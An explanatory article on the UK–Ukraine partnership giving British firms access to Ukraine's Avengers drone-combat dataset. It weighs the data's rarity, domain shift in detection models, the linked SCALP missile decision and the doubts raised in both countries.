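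A strict rule would let the drone finish only an attack that the pilot has just approved, and require it to abort otherwise. The enemy could then defeat most drones by jamming them before the pilot approves an attack, which is the problem Ukraine wants AI to solve. A looser rule would let a drone that has lost contact with its pilot search for artillery and armoured vehicles, but not people, within a small area that civilians have left, until a time limit runs out. The British policy of 2022 seems to allow that, and the ICRC's proposals might too. The ICRC would completely prohibit such drones from targeting infantry, but the British policy does not mention infantry as a separate case.

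## What each country gives and gains

Downing Street presented the partnership as an exchange that would leave both countries better off. Set out as an argument, the official case is:

1. Ukraine has battlefield data that no one else has.
2. Britain has researchers, companies and computing that Ukraine lacks.
3. Putting the two together will produce better weapons sooner.
4. Both countries will therefore gain.

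### How rare the data is

Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said in March that Ukraine's data "exists nowhere else in the world", Interfax-Ukraine reported. Miša Nestor of Swarmer, a US-Ukrainian company, makes the same claim in Defense Magazine's *Ukraine Exchanges Data for British Missiles and Technology* and adds that a lack of good labelled combat data is one of the biggest obstacles to reliable autonomous systems.

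Russia is the obvious rival, since it also flies huge numbers of drones and must have a great deal of footage, but it seems to be worse than Ukraine at organising that footage. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in March that Russia was still trying to develop a system like DELTA. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, called Russia's existing systems a "patchwork" that mostly serves senior commanders. Russia also failed to save much of its drone video because it relied heavily on Western servers. It could catch up if China rented it enough storage.

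Even then, Russia's collection would differ, because each army mostly films the other. Russian drones film Ukrainian trenches and the Western vehicles that Ukraine's allies have donated, while Ukrainian drones film Russian howitzers. The British Army is far more likely to fight Russia than Ukraine, so it needs Ukraine's images.

The United States works with satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press. Private companies have real combat video, though usually less of it. SkyFall trained its Shahed interceptors on thousands of combat videos, and they now spot incoming drones faster than a pilot can, DroneXL reported. Approved buyers in NATO countries can also get labelled Ukrainian footage from the American company Enabled Intelligence. The official claim is therefore too strong if it covers all Ukrainian combat footage, but about right if it covers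 only a large labelled collection that an army adds to every day.

Avengers may not hold Ukraine's rarest data. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has far more up-to-date information on electronic warfare than anyone in the West realises. A picture of a howitzer doesn't show which frequencies a Russian jammer uses. Britain might get that information another way, since Mykhailo Fedorov and John Healey, then the two countries' defence ministers, had already agreed to exchange data systematically on the use of weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies*.

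### Why a good model can do worse elsewhere

A model trained on pictures of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do worse in an Estonian forest, because the pictures there differ systematically from those it trained on. Engineers call this difference domain shift. Training directly reduces the model's average error only on the training pictures.

Part of the loss can come simply from a different mix of conditions. A model's overall detection rate is

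R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each w is the share of targets that appear in one kind of scene and each r is the model's detection rate in that kind of scene. Suppose a model finds 80% of vehicles in open summer fields, 60% along tree lines and 40% in snow. If the test frames contain these in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, the model scores 66%. In a northern winter with proportions of 10, 30 and 60, the same model scores 50%.

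The loss is greater if the training frames contain nothing like the new scenes. A British drone might carry a thermal camera that shows hot objects as black, while most of the training frames show them as white. Engineers who notice the mismatch can fix it by inverting the image. A different lens, denser forest or new camouflage is harder to correct for.

Researchers have measured losses of this kind on civilian pictures. For *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a detector to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and tested it on fields in North America and Australia. It scored about 50% on a measure that counts both missed heads and false detections, compared with about 63% for a detector whose training set included some pictures from the new places. Even small differences between sets of pictures can lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to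 ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of everyday photographs, following the method used for the first as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Newer models were trained on far more pictures and probably lose less. The Ukrainian ministry has published no such comparison for models trained on Avengers, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy they would lose in Estonia or Norway.

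Britain is better placed than most countries to use the Avengers frames, because they show the same Russian equipment it wants to find. Friendly vehicles may be a bigger difficulty. A British detector in Poland would have to distinguish Russian tanks from British and Polish ones, and Avengers probably has few pictures of British or Polish tanks. An officer checking each detection could usually tell from the map which side a tank is on, but a drone searching by itself could attack an ally.

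The usual remedy is to keep training the model on a smaller set of pictures from the new place, mixed with the old ones so that the model does not lose what it had learned. A British company cannot do this in Britain because it cannot take the Avengers frames out of the secure perimeter. It could bring its own pictures into the perimeter, if the ministry allows that. Alternatively, it could adapt the finished model in Britain without the Avengers frames and accept that the model may get worse at recognising what they showed.

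### How fast the data ages

Ukraine's drone designs change on a six-week cycle, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. Tanks change much more slowly. Most of Russia's armour is of Soviet design and keeps the same hull for decades, so the changes are mainly to what crews weld or drape over it.

Suppose a model finds 70% of vehicles that look as they did in training, but only 40% of those that Russia has altered since. If Russia alters 5% of the remaining unaltered vehicles every six weeks, about 36% will be altered after a year, and the model's detection rate will have fallen to about 59%. The model would still be useful, but one for recognising a new type of attack drone could become less useful much faster, because Russia might replace the whole type.

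Ukraine keeps every frame that British companies train on, so sharing data differs from spending money, although DroneXL wrote that Ukraine is spending its data "like a currency". But the data becomes less current if Ukraine waits, and the supply of new combat footage will largely stop when the fighting does. Ukraine therefore has good reason to trade access now, while its partners will still want to come back for more.

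### Better weapons sooner?

SkyFall's interceptors are good evidence that combat video can improve a weapon. They also show that a company can do a lot with a modest collection of footage if it knows exactly what it wants. Several interviewees told Euromaidan Press, in almost the same words, that "it's not about the data, it's what problem you are trying to solve."

"AI for drone swarms" is too vague a problem for a company to plan around. A well-defined problem would be to find self-propelled guns in thermal video from 300 metres up, at night, on a chip that draws less than five watts, with no more than one false alarm an hour. A company could use that to work out which frames it needed, what to collect itself and when it had succeeded. The Declaration provides for the governments to agree on "operational problem sets", so the partnership's success depends a good deal on how specific those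 are. Neither government has published one that detailed.

There is also no evidence yet on speed, because by early December no British company had publicly produced a weapon, or even a model, with Avengers.

### What Britain has put in

Ukraine has plenty of skilled engineers. Its defence ministry built DELTA and a detector that the army uses every day, and the Prime Minister's Office praised Ukraine's "engineering talent" when it announced the deal. But Ukraine probably lacks people with time for long-term research, because its best developers are busy responding to Russia's latest moves. British universities could help most with work that takes years, such as developing methods to train a detector from very few examples of a new vehicle.

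Ukraine's gain in computing capacity is more doubtful. Defense Magazine lists British computing capacity among the things Ukraine gains, but Downing Street did not promise any in its announcement, and the Declaration mentions only "compute pathways", without specifying who would provide them. The only computing in the published arrangements goes from Ukraine to Britain, because British companies using Avengers will train their models on computers that Ukraine controls.

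| | Promised | Visible by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: expertise | Help from universities, researchers and companies | No university or research project named |
| Britain: fibre-optic sensors | A pilot at a British defence site | About to start in August |
| Britain: low-power chips | Joint exploration | No design or manufacturer announced |
| Britain: money | No sum stated | No sum announced |
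| Ukraine: Avengers | Access for British companies and researchers | Competition opened, no winner named |

Neither side had visibly delivered much by then. But the British commitments are far vaguer than the Ukrainian one, and the most advanced project protects a base in Britain.

Britain's Defence Investment Plan includes over £5 billion for AI systems and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, according to Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that thinks this is far too much. On 2 December the Cabinet Office announced the first contracts from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. One of them, worth £3.1 million, went to Arondite for software that lets the armed forces replace one AI model with another without changing the underlying systems. The software contributes to work led by Taskforce RAID and could make it easier to install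 a model trained on Avengers. But none of this money is for Ukraine, and the government did not connect the programme with Avengers.

Britain's funding for Ukraine comes from outside the partnership. Britain has committed £16 billion in military assistance since the full-scale invasion, according to the Prime Minister's Office release on Burnham's visit.

### Was the SCALP decision part of the price?

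On the day of the signing, Burnham also announced that the missile manufacturer MBDA could release classified information on the British components of SCALP. SCALP is the French version of Britain's Storm Shadow, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres. It carries a 450-kilogram warhead for destroying hardened, fixed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SCALP, AASM Hammer, and Aster 30* (2026).

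DroneXL counted the decision as part of what Britain gave in return for access to Avengers, calling it "the sweetener", and Defense Magazine made the same connection in its headline. The connection is plausible. The two announcements came on the same day, Downing Street mentioned SCALP in the summary at the top of its AI release, and governments make some trades without writing them down.

The rest of the evidence points the other way. France had licensed Ukraine to assemble SCALP on 13 July, but, as Großwald's *London Clears MBDA to Release Classified SCALP Component Data* explains, nobody could use the licence while the British part of the design stayed secret. Zelenskyy asked Britain to release it, and Burnham said in Kyiv that he had "approved that request". This is enough to explain the release without Avengers. In the UK Government account of the leaders' talks, Burnham offered SCALP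 as a sign of steadfast support, and the AI partnership comes up later, after a discussion of insurance. UK Defence Journal described the missile decision as a separate authorisation. In September, the government's *UK pledges winter air defence package to boost Ukraine's defences* again listed it as support for Ukraine.

Ukraine had also been offering its data to allies since March without publicly asking for missiles in return, and Denmark later got similar access, apparently without handing over any missile technology. The two British decisions were therefore most likely separate, and Downing Street announced them together because Independence Day was a good day to show support. The claim that Ukraine traded access to Avengers for SCALP is speculation for now, though an account by one of the negotiators could still support it.

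### What the missile decision is worth

If SCALP is counted as part of the exchange, it will still take time to help Ukraine. Arun Dawson, a researcher at King's College London, said in August that the decision would not help Ukraine through the winter and would probably have no effect before 2027 at the earliest, according to NPR's *The UK will help Ukraine make long-range missiles* (2026). He thought Ukraine mainly needed protection from Russian ballistic missiles, though SCALP could destroy some of the sites that launch them. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, said SCALP can penetrate hardened and buried targets in a way that slower drones cannot.

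Estimates of the timing vary widely. Paris and Kyiv wanted a production line by the end of the year, according to Lendon's *Britain's giving Ukraine access to secret missile technology*. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies expected production to take "a number of years rather than a number of months", as Großwald reported. They may be referring to different kinds of production. A Ukrainian arms makers' council thinks the country's industry can assemble the missile from large ready-made blocks, according to РБК-Україна's *У Раді зброярів оцінили, скільки часу піде на складання ракет Storm Shadow/SCALP*. That would be much quicker than making the engine and guidance system in Ukraine, but Ukraine would have to wait for parts from abroad.

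The plan has moved slowly since August. Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, discussed it in early September without giving dates or quantities, according to УНН's *Британия и Франция обсудили запуск производства ракет SCALP в Украине*. In October Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had received all the licences France had promised, Militarnyi reported. By early December there was no public sign that a missile had been assembled in Ukraine.

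### The Russian reaction

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded to the missile by accusing Britain of "fanning the flame" of the war, and Burnham replied, "Who started the fire?" According to Großwald, Peskov also said that Russian forces were gathering information on possible production sites so they could strike them. Savill thought Russia would almost certainly try to destroy such a factory. But he said the decision was "hardly an escalation", since Ukraine had fired SCALP and Storm Shadow missiles at targets inside Russia two years earlier and other Western companies were already helping with repair and production in Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Burnham ups the ante in fight against Russia* (2026).

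Moscow had already withdrawn its ambassador from London in July, and the Russian embassy had warned of "consequences" over Ukraine's reported use of British drones inside Russia, according to Breaking Defense's *UK provides Ukraine classified long-range SCALP missile blueprints*.

The data deal drew a calmer response. The day after the signing, the Russian newspaper Izvestia, whose website receives state funding, published *Первый мститель* ("The First Avenger") (2026). According to its summary, the agreement opens unique opportunities for London, which is close to what Downing Street had told British readers. In November another Russian outlet, Lenta.ru, attacked the missile plan in *Эксперт указал на неспособность Украины наладить серийный выпуск ракет по лицензиям ЕС* (2026). It quoted Xavier Moreau, whom the state news agency TASS had interviewed as a military expert, as saying that Ukraine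 would be unable to mass-produce SCALP. Russian state media have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though Barrie's estimate is not much more encouraging for the next year or two.

### Is it a fair exchange?

The exchange is probably fair in the sense that both countries end up better off than they would without it. Britain gets training frames that it could not collect itself. Ukraine gives up little that it could use in another way, and stands to gain some research and a closer tie with an ally that sends it billions of pounds in aid.

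Nobody can tell whether the two sides contribute about the same value, because Britain has put no figure on its help and access to Avengers has no market price. Judging by the announcements alone, Ukraine's contribution looks larger, since it is offering specific access in return for a general promise of expertise. Counting Britain's £16 billion in military assistance would make Britain's contribution the larger one, but Britain gave most of that aid before access to Avengers was discussed, and gave it because it wanted Ukraine to survive.

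A third test is what each side could have got elsewhere. Ukraine can offer Avengers to as many allies as it likes, and Germany and Denmark have their own data arrangements with it. Britain's access is therefore not exclusive, so Britain should have to give much less in return than it would for exclusive use. Ukraine can get research help from other countries, and would lose little if the British help turned out to be limited. By this test, the terms look reasonable for both. The exchange would be clearly unfair to Ukraine if a British company used Ukrainian frames to build a successful weapon that Ukraine then had to buy at full price. Whether that can happen depends on the unpublished terms on trained models.

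### Doubts in Ukraine

Security worries Ukrainian developers most. Walrus, the National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that training footage could contain highly sensitive information about units' locations, tactics and choice of targets. The secure perimeter and the delay before release address much of this concern, but each country that joins gives Russian spies more people to approach.

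Ukrainian drone makers have a commercial reason to worry as well. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train their models on Avengers, and this access is one of their few advantages over foreign firms with more capital and factories safe from bombing. A British company with the same frames could compete with them for orders from other European armies, and the British Army would probably be its first customer.

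This matters to Ukraine's security as well as its companies' profits, because the country will need a strong arms industry after the war. But keeping foreigners out would protect Ukrainian companies only until the frames became outdated, and it would deprive Ukraine's army of whatever the foreigners invented. Ukraine could reduce the harm by requiring British companies to work with a Ukrainian partner or share export revenue. Neither government has announced such a requirement.

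### Doubts in Britain

One reader who commented on UK Defence Journal's report of the deal asked, reasonably, whether the resulting AI would be safe from foreign buyers, and suspected that many American companies would like to buy access to the same data. The United States had no Avengers agreement when Britain signed. An American company that bought a British start-up would not get the frames, but it would get the engineers and any model they had been allowed to take home.

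The British government can block such a sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which gives ministers power over takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI and defence. But ministers might not use that power against a buyer from the United States, Britain's closest ally. Ukraine's published criteria for companies exclude owners with ties to Russia but not American owners. Ukraine could write into each licence that access ends if the company is sold.

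Ministers seem to share the worry. Healey, by then Chancellor, said in December that he wanted British AI and defence firms to "stay here", and the companies in the £180 million programme keep the intellectual property they create. But as defence secretary, he had signed a partnership with the American company Palantir, announced in the UK Government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Under it, Palantir is to mentor British defence start-ups and help them expand into American markets. That may be good for the start-ups, but it makes the successful ones more likely to end up with American customers and owners. Palantir also supplies the software for the Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine plans to merge with Avengers, so British companies developing "sovereign" AI may be training it on an American system.

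Slow funding could push companies the same way. British military spending is due to rise from £54 billion in 2024 to £80 billion in 2029, according to Drone Wars UK, but small companies can struggle to survive until some of that money reaches them. If each of the 12 companies in the Avengers competition put six engineers on the work for six months, at £100,000 a year per engineer, the group would spend £3.6 million, not much more than Arondite's single contract. The ministry could easily afford that. If it leaves the companies to find the money themselves, some will look for foreign investors, and others will build something they already have a customer for.
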